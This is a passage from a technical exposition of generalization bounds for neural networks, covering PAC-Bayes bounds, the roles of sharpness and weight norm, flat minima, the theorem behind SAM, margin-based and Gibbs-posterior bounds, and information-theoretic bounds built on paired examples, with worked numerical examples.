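Increasing the noise level σ raises the second term and lowers the third. For n = 50,000, ‖w‖ = 20 and δ = 0.05, the KL divergence at σ = 0.1 is 400/0.02 = 20,000 and the norm term is about 0.45. At σ = 0.2, the KL divergence is 5,000 and the norm term is about 0.22. The logarithm adds only 9.1 to either KL divergence, so its exact form hardly affects the bound. In Neyshabur and colleagues' version, which has a factor of 4, the norm term is much larger, about 2.5 at σ = 0.1.

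More noise raises the training error, and how fast it does so depends on the minimum. Imagine two networks that both have this norm and fit every training example. Each example gets the wrong label once the noise moves the weights by more than a distance t in some direction particular to that example. At the flat minimum t is 0.6, and at the sharp one it is 0.2. The sharpness at each σ is then the chance that a Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ exceeds t. (The entries below are rounded separately.)

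| σ | Norm term | Sharpness, flat minimum | Bound, flat minimum | Sharpness, sharp minimum | Bound, sharp minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.447 | 0.000 | 0.447 | 0.023 | 0.470 |
| 0.2 | 0.224 | 0.001 | 0.225 | 0.159 | 0.382 |
| 0.3 | 0.149 | 0.023 | 0.172 | 0.252 | 0.402 |
| 0.4 | 0.112 | 0.067 | 0.179 | 0.309 | 0.421 |
| 0.5 | 0.090 | 0.115 | 0.205 | 0.345 | 0.435 |

At σ = 0.1 the two minima have nearly the same bound, because the noise is too weak to do much damage at either. The flat minimum has an advantage because it tolerates σ = 0.3, where the norm term is a third as large. Its best bound is 0.17, against 0.38 for the sharp minimum. Both bounds apply to the perturbed classifier, and the network with weights exactly w could in principle have a higher error.

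Picking the best row from the table is invalid because σ is part of the prior, which must be chosen before seeing the data. A valid search fixes a list of candidate values in advance and divides δ among them. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) searches fewer than 20,000 preset values this way, which adds at most ln 20,000 ≈ 9.9 to the KL divergence. In the example, that would raise the flat minimum's bound of 0.172 by about 0.0003.

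The same trade-off applies to networks that run on noisy hardware, except that one noise level is already fixed. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the loss of a network whose weights will have Gaussian noise of a known size added to them. Training with more noise than that can tighten the bound, so training at exactly the known level is not always best.

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) balances a norm term against the trace of the Hessian for transformers, the architecture behind large language models. The trace changes as the noise moves the weights, and the paper's proved limit on that change was too loose to be practical, so the paper uses an estimate from experiments instead. The resulting number is more realistic, but it is no longer a guaranteed bound on test error.

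### Why sharpness needs the norm

The inequality is false without the norm term. If a network has ReLU units, which output max(z, 0), and no constant offsets, multiplying all its weights by 10 changes no predicted label. But it makes noise of a given σ ten times smaller relative to the weights. In the example, the distance t at the sharp minimum grows from 0.2 to 2, and the sharpness there at σ = 0.2 falls from 0.159 to practically zero.

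Scaling up the weights also flattens a network that has memorized random labels and gets 90% of new examples wrong. With enough scaling, its sharpness at any fixed σ becomes arbitrarily small, so no bound on test error can depend on this kind of sharpness alone. The norm term offsets this because it grows in proportion to the weights. At σ = 0.2 it rises from 0.22 to 2.2, and the lowest total for the scaled network is still 0.38, now at σ = 2.

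The norm alone fails for the opposite reason. Dividing all the weights by 10 shrinks the norm term, but noise of the same σ then ruins the predictions.

The problem also appears in real networks without deliberate scaling. Neyshabur and colleagues trained VGG networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that, on the smaller subsets, networks trained on random labels had lower worst-case sharpness than those trained on true labels. When they plotted expected sharpness against KL divergence as the noise varied, the two groups were in the correct order, with networks trained on random labels having the larger norm at the same expected sharpness.

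In another experiment, they trained networks on 10,000 correctly labelled images plus a varying number of randomly labelled ones. All the networks fitted the 10,000 images perfectly, but test error rose with the number of random labels. Worst-case sharpness tracked this rise poorly, but sharpness combined with the norm did better. But when they widened a two-layer network on the MNIST handwritten digits, the combined measure stopped improving beyond 128 hidden units, even though test error kept falling.

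The 1/σ² measure that Jiang and colleagues used drops ‖w‖² from the KL divergence, so it compares networks fairly only when their norms are similar. *Rényi Sharpness* lists this measure beside a version that keeps the norm.

### What happens when a premise fails

The bound rests on a prior fixed in advance, independent examples and a bounded loss. Each of these does real work in the proof.

The prior must not depend on the training set, because the proof swaps the average over training sets with the average over weights drawn from the prior. If the prior were centred on the trained weights after training, the KL divergence would be zero, and with n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05 the last term of the bound would shrink to 0.0095. For a network that has memorized random labels, with σ small enough to make the sharpness negligible, the formula would then give a test error below 1%, when the true test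 error is about 90%.

This rule is easy to break by accident. Neyshabur and colleagues also consider noise scaled to the size of each weight, with standard deviation σᵢ = α|wᵢ| + β, and give the KL divergence as the sum of wᵢ²/(2σᵢ²). That formula requires a prior with the same σᵢ, which depend on the trained weights. The result is therefore not a valid bound without a further argument, though it may still be a useful measure for comparing networks.

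One legitimate way to get a better prior is to centre it on the random initial weights, which exist before training begins, so that the distance travelled in training replaces the norm. Another is to split the sample, choose the prior with one part and evaluate the bound on the other. If half of the 50,000 examples are used to choose the prior and the final weights end up at a distance of 5 from its centre, the last term at σ = 0.1 is about 0.16 instead of 0.45, even though only 25,000 examples remain for the bound.

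Alquier also describes a theorem by Dziugaite and Roy that lets the prior depend on all the data, provided that replacing one example barely changes the distribution of the prior. The bound then has an extra term that grows with the amount of change allowed.

The n in the bound is the number of independent examples. If a dataset of 50,000 photographs contains ten copies each of 5,000 distinct ones, n is 5,000, and the norm term at σ = 0.2 is 0.71. Using n = 50,000 would wrongly give 0.22. Flipped and cropped copies, which are common in image training, raise the same issue.

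The change of measure does not require independent examples, so theorists have extended the bound by replacing only the concentration step. *PAC-Bayesian Inequalities for Martingales* (2011) does this for certain sequences in which each observation may depend on earlier ones. Independent examples may also come from several different distributions, but the bound then concerns the average error over those distributions and gives no guarantee for photographs from a new source.

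Cross-entropy violates the third premise because it has no upper limit. A rare kind of example with an enormous loss might never appear in the training set and still account for most of the test loss. The bound keeps its form if one clips the loss or assumes that large losses are about as rare as under a Gaussian distribution.

Weaker assumptions can make the bound much looser. Alquier's theorem needs only a finite variance, but it replaces the KL divergence with the chi-square divergence, which averages the square of Q/P. For the two Gaussians in the example, at σ = 0.1, the chi-square divergence is about e^40,000. Holland later recovered the KL divergence with a modified loss that is less sensitive to extreme values. For classification, it is simpler to apply the bound to the zero-one loss.

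### Faster rates from flatness

The square root makes McAllester's bound shrink slowly, since halving the last term takes four times as much data. Maurer in fact proved something stronger. Write kl(a‖b) for the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b. His theorem is

kl(E_Q[r] ‖ E_Q[R]) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n,

and the square-root form follows because kl(a‖b) is at least 2(a − b)².

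If the perturbed classifier makes no training errors, the left side is −ln(1 − E_Q[R]), and the test error is at most 1 − e^(−B), where B is the right side. With a KL divergence of 5,000, this bound is 0.095 instead of 0.22, and doubling the data roughly halves it. The bound improves most when the noisy training error is close to zero, and a flat minimum keeps that error near zero at larger σ. For the flat minimum in the table, the bound at σ = 0.3 falls from 0.17 to about 0.10.

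Haddouche, Viallard and colleagues (2025), in *A PAC-Bayesian Link Between Generalisation and Flat Minima*, which first appeared in 2024, derive a 1/n rate in which flatness appears explicitly. They measure it by the gradient of the loss on single examples, averaged over the noise. For a Gaussian posterior, and one choice of the theorem's free parameter, their bound is

E_Q[test loss] ≤ 2E_Q[training loss] + 2C(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n + σ²G/C.

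G is the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the weights, averaged over new examples and over Q. It is small if the loss on typical examples is nearly flat across the region Q covers. The bound holds for all n at once and falls like 1/n until it reaches a floor set by the training loss and G.

The constant C comes from an assumption called quadratic self-boundedness. If the loss on each new example is averaged over Q and then squared, the mean of these squares must be at most C times the expected test loss. Any loss between 0 and C satisfies this, and so do some unbounded losses. The theorem also assumes a prior fixed in advance, a loss differentiable in the weights, and a posterior that obeys a Poincaré inequality. This inequality bounds the variance of any smooth function under the posterior by a constant times its average squared gradient. For Gaussian noise the constant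 is σ².

The proof begins with a PAC-Bayes bound that contains the average squared loss. Haddouche and colleagues split this average into the variance over Q and the square of the mean. They use the Poincaré inequality to bound the variance by the gradient term, and self-boundedness to bound the squared mean by C times the test loss. They then move the test loss term to the left side.

For a loss between 0 and 1, however, the 1/n rate does not need flatness in this form. The square of such a loss never exceeds the loss, so the same proof gives the bound with C = 1 and no gradient term. The gradient version is better only if C is well below 1. In the running example at σ = 0.2, lowering C from 1 to 0.45 cuts the KL term from 0.20 to 0.09 but adds a gradient term of 0.09G, so it helps only if G is below about 1.2.

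Haddouche and colleagues measured C on a small four-layer convolutional network, using a bounded version of cross-entropy. C fell from about 0.55 to 0.45 during training on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing images. This supports the assumption, but they used σ = 0.0001. With a prior centred at zero and a weight norm of 20, the KL divergence at that σ would be 20 billion, so the experiment does not show that the bound gives a useful number. The theorem does not cover the zero-one loss, which has no useful gradient.

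G is an average over new examples, so it cannot be computed from the training set. A second theorem replaces G with an average over the training examples, but it assumes that the gradients change smoothly and satisfy a self-boundedness condition of their own.

A third theorem appears not to depend on the norm. It concerns the Gibbs posterior, which multiplies the prior density by exp(−γ × training loss), where γ sets how strongly the data influence the posterior. For a Gaussian prior with standard deviation σ, the KL divergence is at most ½γ²σ² times the average squared gradient of the training loss. A flat region therefore lowers both the KL divergence and the training loss under noise.

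But the limit still depends on the norm of the weights. At the most probable weights w of a Gibbs posterior, the gradients of the data term and the log prior cancel, so the loss gradient has length ‖w‖/(γσ²). Substituting this length into the limit gives ‖w‖²/2σ², which is exactly the KL divergence between the two Gaussians.

More recent work tries to use which directions are flat, as well as how flat the minimum is. *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026) studies stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method that follows gradients on small random batches. The paper's bound is tighter when the final weights vary most from run to run along directions in which the loss is flat.

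*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) instead measures curvature relative to the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly each change in the weights affects the network's predicted probabilities. It assumes that the Hessian is at most a constant times this matrix and derives a PAC-Bayes bound that increases with the rescaled sharpness.

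One step in the bound's proof wrongly limits the average rise in loss under Gaussian noise to ½σ² times the largest Hessian eigenvalue, when the correct factor is the Hessian's trace. The next line uses the trace of the Fisher matrix, which is large enough to repair the mistake to second order. More seriously, the bound gets worse as the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix falls. With 50,000 training images and ten classes, the matrix has at most 450,000 non-zero eigenvalues, so its smallest eigenvalue is zero for a network with 1.6 million weights.

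## From randomly perturbed weights to the trained classifier

A PAC-Bayes bound limits the test error of a classifier that adds fresh noise to its weights before every prediction. People deploy the trained network with its weights w unperturbed, and the two can behave very differently. For example, a classifier with a single weight u might give class A the score u² − 0.0001 and class B the score 0, on data where every example belongs to A. At u = 0 the classifier is always wrong. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 added, it is wrong only when u lands within 0.01 of zero, which happens about 8% of the time. Training would not stop at u = 0, but the example rules out any general theorem that carries a bound from the perturbed classifier to the unperturbed network unchanged and without further assumptions. The known methods all change the classifier, add an assumption or loosen the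 bound.

### Voting over perturbed networks

The simplest approach replaces the random draw with a vote: many perturbed copies of the network classify each input, and the prediction is the label that most of them choose. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) gives the standard argument. The vote can be wrong on an example only if at least half of the copies are wrong on it. So if the copies' average error over all examples is e, the vote is wrong on at most a share 2e of them. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) traces the factor of 2 to Langford and Shawe-Taylor in 2002. The flat minimum in the running example (weight norm 20, n = 50,000) had a bound of 0.172 for the perturbed classifier, so its bound for the vote is 0.344.

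The factor of 2 is usually pessimistic. If the copies make their mistakes independently, and each is wrong 17% of the time on every example, a vote of many copies is almost never wrong. A second-order bound limits the vote's error to four times the probability that two independently drawn copies are both wrong on the same example. With independent mistakes, this gives 4 × 0.17² ≈ 0.12, which is below the error of a single copy. *Learning Stochastic Majority Votes by Minimizing a PAC-Bayes Generalization Bound* (2021) points out that if all the copies make the same mistakes, the bound is 4e, twice the simple bound. The KL penalty also doubles, because the PAC-Bayes bound now concerns pairs of networks.

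For a two-class classifier whose score is linear in its weights, the majority vote of the perturbed copies is the same classifier as the unperturbed one, because the noise is symmetric about w and more than half of the copies therefore always agree with w. A deep network's scores are not linear in its weights, so the vote is a different classifier, and it takes many times as long to run.

*A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) avoids the vote by splitting the perturbed classifier's error e into two parts. Let a be its error rate on the examples that the unperturbed network gets wrong, and b its error rate on those that the network gets right. If R is the network's own test error, then e = Ra + (1 − R)b, so

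R = (e − b)/(a − b).

With a = ½ and b = 0, this gives the factor of 2 again. With e = 0.17, a = 0.9 and b = 0.05, it gives R = 0.14, so the network has a lower error than its noisy copies. But a and b are averages over new examples, and each needs its own PAC-Bayes bound. This is a serious obstacle for a when the network interpolates, because it then misclassifies no training examples from which a could be estimated.

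### The margin lemma

Another way to get a bound for the trained network itself is to require that noise in the weights barely changes its scores. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, state the lemma for any classifier with real-valued scores. The margin γ > 0 and the prior P are fixed before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, the bound then holds for all weights w and all random perturbations v such that, with probability at least ½, adding v to w changes every score by less than γ/4 on every possible input.

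test error of w ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + 4√( (KL + ln(6n/δ)) / (n − 1) )

Here KL is the divergence between the distribution of w + v and the prior. The left side has no noise in it.

The proof keeps only perturbations that move every score by less than γ/4. A margin is a difference of two scores, so it moves by less than γ/2. If the network w mislabels a new example, its margin there is at most zero, so every remaining perturbed network has a margin below γ/2 on that example. The test error of w is therefore at most the rate at which the perturbed networks have margins below γ/2. PAC-Bayes bounds that rate in terms of the same rate on the training set. If a perturbed network has a margin below γ/2 on a training example, w has a margin below γ there, so the final bound relates the test error of w to its own training margins.

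Discarding perturbations changes the posterior, which raises the KL divergence. Since at least half of the probability remains, the new divergence is at most 2(KL + 1). In the running example with σ = 0.3, where KL is 2,222, this raises the norm term from 0.15 to 0.21. The lemma as stated gives 0.85, but almost all of the increase over 0.15 comes from loose constants that a sharper PAC-Bayes bound would remove.

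The condition "on any possible input" loosens the bound more. Take a score of the form w·x, where x is a vector of 3,072 numbers (the size of a CIFAR-10 image) with length at most 1. For one fixed input of length 1, noise of standard deviation σ typically moves the score by about σ. But some input of length 1 points in the same direction as the noise vector, and its score moves by the length of that vector, about 55σ. The lemma has to cover that input even if no real photograph resembles it. Keeping the largest change in the score within γ/4 therefore requires noise about 55 times smaller than for one fixed input, which makes the KL divergence about 3,000 times larger.

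A larger margin γ allows more noise, proportionally so if the scores respond linearly to it, and this shrinks the KL term, but more training examples then fall below the margin. Since γ must be fixed in advance, trying several values means dividing δ among them.

Neyshabur and colleagues then use the norms of a deep network's layers to bound how much noise in the weights can change its scores. Combined with the lemma, this gives a bound on test error that depends on those norms and on the margin.

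### Noise-resilience one input at a time

*Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) weakens the condition by fixing the input before drawing the noise. It calls a network noise-resilient at an example if noise changes the network's margin there by more than γ/2 with probability at most 1/√n, which is 0.45% for 50,000 examples. In the linear example, a Gaussian change exceeds 2.8σ with about that probability, so the network has to tolerate a change of 2.8σ instead of 55σ.

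Their theorem, applied to the margin alone, bounds the test error of the unperturbed network by the sum of

- the share of training examples with margin below γ,
- the share of training examples at which the network is not noise-resilient,
- the share of new examples at which it is not noise-resilient, and
- 2√((2KL + ln(2n/δ))/(n − 1)) + 2/√(n − 1).

The argument resembles the one for the margin lemma. If the network mislabels a new example at which it is resilient, nearly all its perturbed copies have margins below γ/2 on that example. Correcting for the few exceptions adds at most 1/(√n − 1), which is less than half a percentage point for n = 50,000.

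The third item is difficult because it is an average over new examples, and the learner has only the training examples. Assuming that resilience carries over to new examples would assume much of the conclusion, so Nagarajan and Kolter prove it in stages. They choose a sequence of properties of the network at a given input, ordered so that whenever the earlier properties take good values, noise barely changes the next one. A PAC-Bayes bound carries the first property from training examples to new ones. Most new inputs then have a good value of that property, so noise barely changes the next property on them, and another PAC-Bayes bound carries that one over. The process continues to the last property, the margin. Each stage needs its own bound, so the final KL term grows in proportion to the number of properties, which is of the order of the network's depth.

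For ReLU networks, the properties are the sizes of the hidden layers' outputs, the sensitivity of each layer to the ones below it, and the sizes of the pre-activations, which are the numbers that enter the ReLU units. When a pre-activation is close to zero, slight noise can switch its unit on or off, and the proof requires that no unit switches. The bound therefore grows with the inverse of the smallest pre-activation, in absolute value, across all units and training examples.

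In practice, the pre-activation term makes the bound very large. Nagarajan and Kolter measured the bound's terms for networks with 40 units per layer trained on MNIST. The other terms were mostly between 1 and 100. The pre-activation term was about 10,000 even after they ignored the worst 5% of training examples, and orders of magnitude larger when they did not. Ignoring the half of the units with the smallest pre-activations reduced it to about 100, but the theorem does not permit that. For shallow networks, their full bound was far larger than earlier norm-based bounds, and it became smaller only at a depth of 28 layers. The theorem therefore applies to the trained network itself, but the condition its proof needs rarely holds strongly enough to give a useful bound.

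This whole approach may also be limited. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), by the same two researchers, argues that the two main ways of removing the noise from a PAC-Bayes bound both lead to two-sided uniform convergence. Such a bound controls the gap between training and test error, in both directions, for every classifier the training method is likely to produce. The paper gives learning problems where any bound of this kind is nearly vacuous even though the trained classifier does well. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect, but do not prove, that every way of removing the noise has this weakness.

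### The all-layer margin

Wei and Ma (2019), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, do without random noise altogether. They ask how large a disturbance inside the network it takes to change the label of one example. Write the network as layers f₁, …, f_k, and add a disturbance δᵢ to the output of each, scaled by the size of that layer's input:

hᵢ = fᵢ(hᵢ₋₁) + δᵢ‖hᵢ₋₁‖.

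The all-layer margin m of an example is the smallest √(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δ_k‖²) for which the perturbations δ₁, …, δ_k make the network mislabel the example. It is zero if the network already mislabels the example. For a two-class linear classifier with inputs of length 1, it equals the ordinary margin.

The all-layer margin is defined by disturbing layer outputs, but it also measures flatness in the weights. Changing a layer's weight matrix by ΔWᵢ changes the layer's output by at most ‖ΔWᵢ‖ times the size of its input, where ‖ΔWᵢ‖ is the largest factor by which ΔWᵢ can stretch a vector. The disturbances are scaled by input size, so they include every such change. An example with all-layer margin m therefore keeps its predicted label under any weight changes with √(Σ‖ΔWᵢ‖²) < m. The margin measures the worst-case sharpness of the zero-one loss for each example.

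For all networks that fit every training example, Wei and Ma prove that with high probability

test error ≲ (C₁ + … + C_k)/√n × √(average of 1/m² over the training examples) × log² n,

plus a term of order 1/n up to logarithms. Cᵢ measures the complexity of layer i and typically grows with a weight norm, and the sign ≲ hides a constant. The proof rests on the fact that replacing one set of layers with another changes m by at most the root of the summed squared differences between the layers. One can always absorb a difference between two layers into the disturbance. A fine enough list of representative layers thus yields a fine enough list of representative margins, and the complexities of the layers add up. For the ordinary margin of a deep network they multiply instead, which can make the bound exponential in the depth.

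Averaging 1/m² also makes the bound less sensitive to a single example than a bound that depends only on the worst one. If 49,999 training examples have m = 1 and one has m = 0.001, the square root of the average is about 4.6, whereas the largest 1/m is 1,000.

The bound still falls below 1 only under very favourable conditions. With 50,000 examples, log² n/√n is about 0.52 (using natural logarithms), so even if the hidden constant is 1, the layer complexities times the averaged inverse margin must be less than 2. Finding m exactly is also hard, so Wei and Ma derive a lower limit on it from computable quantities, for networks with smooth activations.

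They also trained networks to have larger all-layer margins by perturbing every hidden layer in the direction that raises the loss. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the best validation error of a 28-layer WideResNet, a standard image classifier, from 3.82% to 3.00%. With 20% of the training labels randomized, the error fell from 8.17% to 6.01%. Each figure comes from a single run. The gain is more direct evidence for the training method than for the bound, because the method may also have changed weight norms and other properties.

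### The theorem behind SAM

The researchers who introduced SAM motivated it with a theorem in which worst-case sharpness bounds the test loss of the unperturbed network. In its full form, Theorem 2 of Foret and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test loss at w ≤ max L(w + v) + √( [p ln(1 + (‖w‖²/ρ²)(1 + √(ln n / p))²) + 4 ln(n/δ) + Õ(1)] / (n − 1) ),

where the maximum runs over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ ρ, p is the number of weights, and Õ(1) stands for logarithmic terms. The theorem assumes that adding Gaussian noise to w does not lower the test loss on average.

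The proof begins with a Gaussian posterior centred on w, with standard deviation σ, and a Gaussian prior centred at zero. For a given posterior, the KL divergence is smallest when the prior's variance is σ² + ‖w‖²/p. But that value depends on the trained weights, so the learner cannot use it to set the prior.

Foret and colleagues get around this with a grid of variances fixed in advance, c·exp((1 − j)/p) for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, where c depends only on ρ, n and p. Neighbouring values differ by a factor of e^(1/p), which for a million weights is one part in a million. The grid has to be this fine because the KL divergence contains p/2 times the logarithm of the variance. With this spacing, rounding the ideal variance up to the next grid value adds at most ½ to the KL divergence, which is then at most

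½[1 + p ln(1 + ‖w‖²/(pσ²))].

A union bound accounts for choosing the variance from a grid. The jth variance gets a failure probability of 6δ/(π²j²), and these probabilities sum to δ, so the PAC-Bayes bounds for all the variances hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 50,000 and the Inception network's 1.65 million weights, this adds about 31 to a numerator in the millions. The grid does not need to cover very large weights, because the bound already exceeds 1 for them.

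The bound so far contains the average training loss under noise. Foret and colleagues replace this average with the maximum training loss over a ball of radius ρ. For a noise vector v, ‖v‖²/σ² has a chi-square distribution with p degrees of freedom, which is tightly concentrated around p. With probability at least 1 − 1/√n, v therefore has length at most σ(√p + √(ln n)). Setting ρ equal to this limit puts nearly all the noise inside the ball, where the loss is at most the maximum. The remaining probability, at most 1/√n, adds at most 1/√n to the average if the loss never exceeds 1. They then use the assumption about the test loss to remove the noise from the left side.

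Replacing the average with the maximum only loosens the bound, so the proof gives no reason to prefer the worst-case sharpness that SAM minimizes over average-case sharpness.

This step also makes the bound much looser. For the Inception network at SAM's default ρ = 0.05, the noise on each weight has σ ≈ 0.00004, because the whole noise vector must fit inside the ball. With a weight norm of 20, the square-root term is then about 20, and any value above 1 makes the bound vacuous. Bringing the term below 1 would take a ρ of about 114, more than five times the weight norm.

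### Where the noise assumption can fail

Foret and colleagues expect the assumption to hold for the final trained weights, but not necessarily for every w. For a small σ, noise changes a smooth test loss on average by about ½σ² times the trace of the test loss's Hessian. Where that trace is negative, noise lowers the test loss and the assumption fails. The trace cannot be negative at a minimum of the test loss, but training stops at a minimum of the training loss, and the test loss may well curve downwards in directions where the training loss is flat.

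Cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, so if the scores are linear in the weights, noise can never lower the average loss and the assumption always holds. It can fail for deep networks and for the zero-one loss. Suppose a network mislabels 10% of new examples, but would label each of them correctly if the weights moved by 0.1 in a suitable direction. Suppose also that the other 90% would keep their correct labels unless the weights moved by at least 1. Noise of σ = 0.1 then corrects about 16% of the mistakes and creates almost none, so the test error falls from 10% to 8.4%. A bound on the noisy network's error could then be lower than the trained network's error.

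At σ = 0.00004, a violation of this assumption would be harmless, since even a trace of −10,000 would lower the test loss by less than 0.00001. A violation can matter at the much larger noise levels needed for a useful norm term. The theorem states the assumption for noise of standard deviation ρ on every weight, but the proof needs it at the far smaller σ. One could check the assumption on held-back data, but those data also give a direct estimate of the test error.

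### From cross-entropy to an error rate

The theorem also requires a loss between 0 and 1, which rules out ordinary cross-entropy because it has no upper limit. Both the PAC-Bayes step and the 1/√n allowance for noise outside the ball depend on the loss staying in that range.

A bound on cross-entropy does limit the error rate, because every mislabelled example has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.693. For new examples, as for training examples,

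error rate ≤ mean cross-entropy / ln 2.

A misclassified example has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, or 0.693, so a mean cross-entropy of 0.05 allows an error rate of at most 0.05/0.693, or 7.2%. The error rate reaches that limit only if every misclassified example is an exact tie between two classes and every other example has zero loss. Confident mistakes lower the limit. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 1% whenever it is wrong, each mistake has a loss of 4.6, and the error rate is at most 1.1%.

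Capping the cross-entropy at ln 2 also solves the problem of the unbounded loss. Divided by ln 2, the capped loss lies between 0 and 1 and still equals 1 on every misclassified example, so any upper bound on its test average is also an upper bound on test error. Theorem 2 applies to this loss if adding noise to the weights does not lower its test average. But the cap makes the loss non-convex, so this condition can fail even in a linear model.

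For the perturbed classifier, it is better to use the training cross-entropy to bound the training zero-one error, then apply McAllester's bound to the zero-one loss. Bounding the test cross-entropy and then dividing by ln 2 would also enlarge the KL term by 44%.

### One network drawn from the Gibbs posterior

Every conversion so far starts from noise around a trained network. Maurer (2025), in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures*, starts instead from a training method that is itself random. The Gibbs algorithm draws one network h from the Gibbs posterior, the prior reweighted by exp(−β × training loss). Let V(t) be the prior probability of all networks with training loss at most t. For a loss between 0 and 1 and n ≥ 8, with probability at least 1 − δ over both the training set and the draw,

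kl(training loss of h ‖ test loss of h) ≤ (Λ + ln(2√n/δ))/n,

where Λ is the smallest value, over all a, of βa + ln(1/V(training loss of h + a)).

With the zero-one loss, this bounds the test error of h directly, with no factor of 2, no margin and no assumption about noise. The proof applies Markov's inequality jointly to the training set and the drawn network, instead of averaging over the posterior. This replaces the KL divergence with the logarithm of the ratio of posterior to prior density at h. That ratio is large only if few networks fit the data, because the Gibbs posterior spreads its probability over all that do. Counting only the networks whose loss is at most a above that of h gives the formula for Λ.

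Prior volume takes the place of sharpness here. A wide minimum occupies more of the prior than a narrow one, so it makes V larger and the bound smaller. But V adds up the volume of all the minima that fit about as well, wherever they are. If one wide minimum accounts for nearly all of V, a network that happens to come from a narrow minimum with the same training loss gets exactly the same bound. So the theorem supports a preference for flat minima at the level of the whole loss surface, and cannot rank two networks drawn from the same posterior. (The draw itself does favour the wide minimum.)

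Setting a = 1 gives V = 1 and Λ ≤ β, a bound that ignores the data and becomes vacuous once β exceeds n. For larger β, the volume matters. In Maurer's rough illustration for a dataset like MNIST, n is 10,000, β is 100,000 and the best a is about 0.001. If the networks with training loss below 0.001 make up e⁻¹⁰⁰ of the prior, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, then Λ is about 200 and a network with zero training loss has a test error of at most about 2%. Good generalization is therefore possible even when low-loss networks make up only a tiny share of the prior. For random labels, Maurer shows that the share of networks with small training error must be small.

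The same figures make the bound hard to use, because nobody can estimate a probability of 10⁻⁴⁴ by sampling networks from the prior, and Maurer concedes that the volume seems incomputable. The guarantee also covers only draws from the Gibbs posterior, or from similar distributions in which the density falls smoothly as the training loss rises, and ordinary training at best approximates such a draw.

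*Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil, 2025) shows how to estimate the log density without measuring any volume. For a network with zero training loss, it equals the area under the curve of the Gibbs posterior's average training loss against β, from zero up to the value used. If the loss drops quickly while β is still small, the area is small and the bound is good. With random labels, the loss stays high until β is larger, even if it eventually gets close to zero.

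They approximated the Gibbs posterior by adding noise to each gradient step during training. A rigorous version would need step sizes of around 10⁻⁷ for their smallest network, which is impractical. Instead they rescaled the area by the smallest factor that kept the bound for randomly labelled data at or above the true error, which is 50% with two classes, and assumed that the same factor suits the true labels. On ten-class MNIST, their bound was 24.7% for a fully connected network with a test error of 3.4%, and 20.3% for a convolutional network with a test error of 1.8%. These bounds are for the average error of networks drawn from the posterior, and because of the rescaling they are estimates without a guarantee.

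## λ-sharpness and bounds for zero-one loss over repeated training

The Gibbs algorithm draws its network at random, so a bound for it describes the training method as much as any one network. λ-sharpness is also a property of a training method, defined by averaging over many training runs on fresh samples. Wang and Mao (2023) introduced it in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples* as part of a bound on the gap between test error and training error.

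The λ in λ-sharpness is a number between 0 and 1 that the analyst chooses, and it is unrelated to the Hessian eigenvalue λ_max. Letters in front of "flat" or "sharp" are usually parameters of a particular definition, so a label such as "(λ, G)-flat" shares only the letter. *Flat Minima and Generalization*, for example, calls a minimum ρ-flat if the loss is zero everywhere within distance ρ of it. *Robustly Learning a Single Neuron via Sharpness* (2023) calls a function μ-sharp if it rises by at least μ/2 times the squared distance from its nearest minimizer. *The Curvature Rate λ* (2025) concerns sharpness with respect to a network's inputs, not its weights. Wang and Mao's definition appears to be the only published one under the name λ-sharpness.

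### Paired examples and coin flips

The bound uses a construction that Steinke and Zakynthinou introduced in 2020. It starts with 2n examples arranged in n rows of two. For each row, a fair coin flip decides which example goes into the training set, and the other is kept as a new example. The training set is then an ordinary sample of n independent examples, and training is unchanged.

Now suppose that someone sees whether the trained network mislabels the left-hand example of a row, but does not see the coin. If the network gets 2% of training examples and 5% of new examples wrong, a mistake suggests that the example was new, with odds of 5 to 2. Mutual information measures how much the loss reveals about the coin on average. It ranges from 0 to ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, which is one bit. With training error a and test error b in every row, it is

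I = H((a + b)/2) − ½H(a) − ½H(b),

where H(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x). For 2% and 5%, I is 0.0034 nats. If the two error rates are equal, I is zero, because a mistake is then no clue at all.

Older information-theoretic bounds depended on how much the weights reveal about the training set, which can be infinite when the data and weights are continuous and training is deterministic. The paired construction avoids this problem because its coins carry only n bits in total. Later work replaced the weights with the network's predictions, then with the losses on the two examples in each pair. Each step discards information, so it cannot raise the mutual information. Lu, Frey and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* that this progression has reached bounds that describe the gap exactly.

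Wang and Mao replaced the two losses with their difference. If a method always fits its training set, the losses in a row differ exactly when the network mislabels the new example, and the difference then shows how the coin landed. The mutual information divided by ln 2 therefore equals the test error.

To get this exactness, one must estimate the mutual information, which requires labelled examples outside the training set and many training runs. Anyone who has these can average the losses on the new examples instead. The bounds therefore help explain a gap that one could already measure, but unlike a PAC-Bayes bound, they do not certify a network from its training data alone.

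### The definition of F(λ)

For the example Zᵢ in position i of the training set, and weights W produced by training, Wang and Mao define

Fᵢ(λ) = E[ℓ(W, Zᵢ) − (1 + λ) E[ℓ(W, Zᵢ) | Zᵢ]]².

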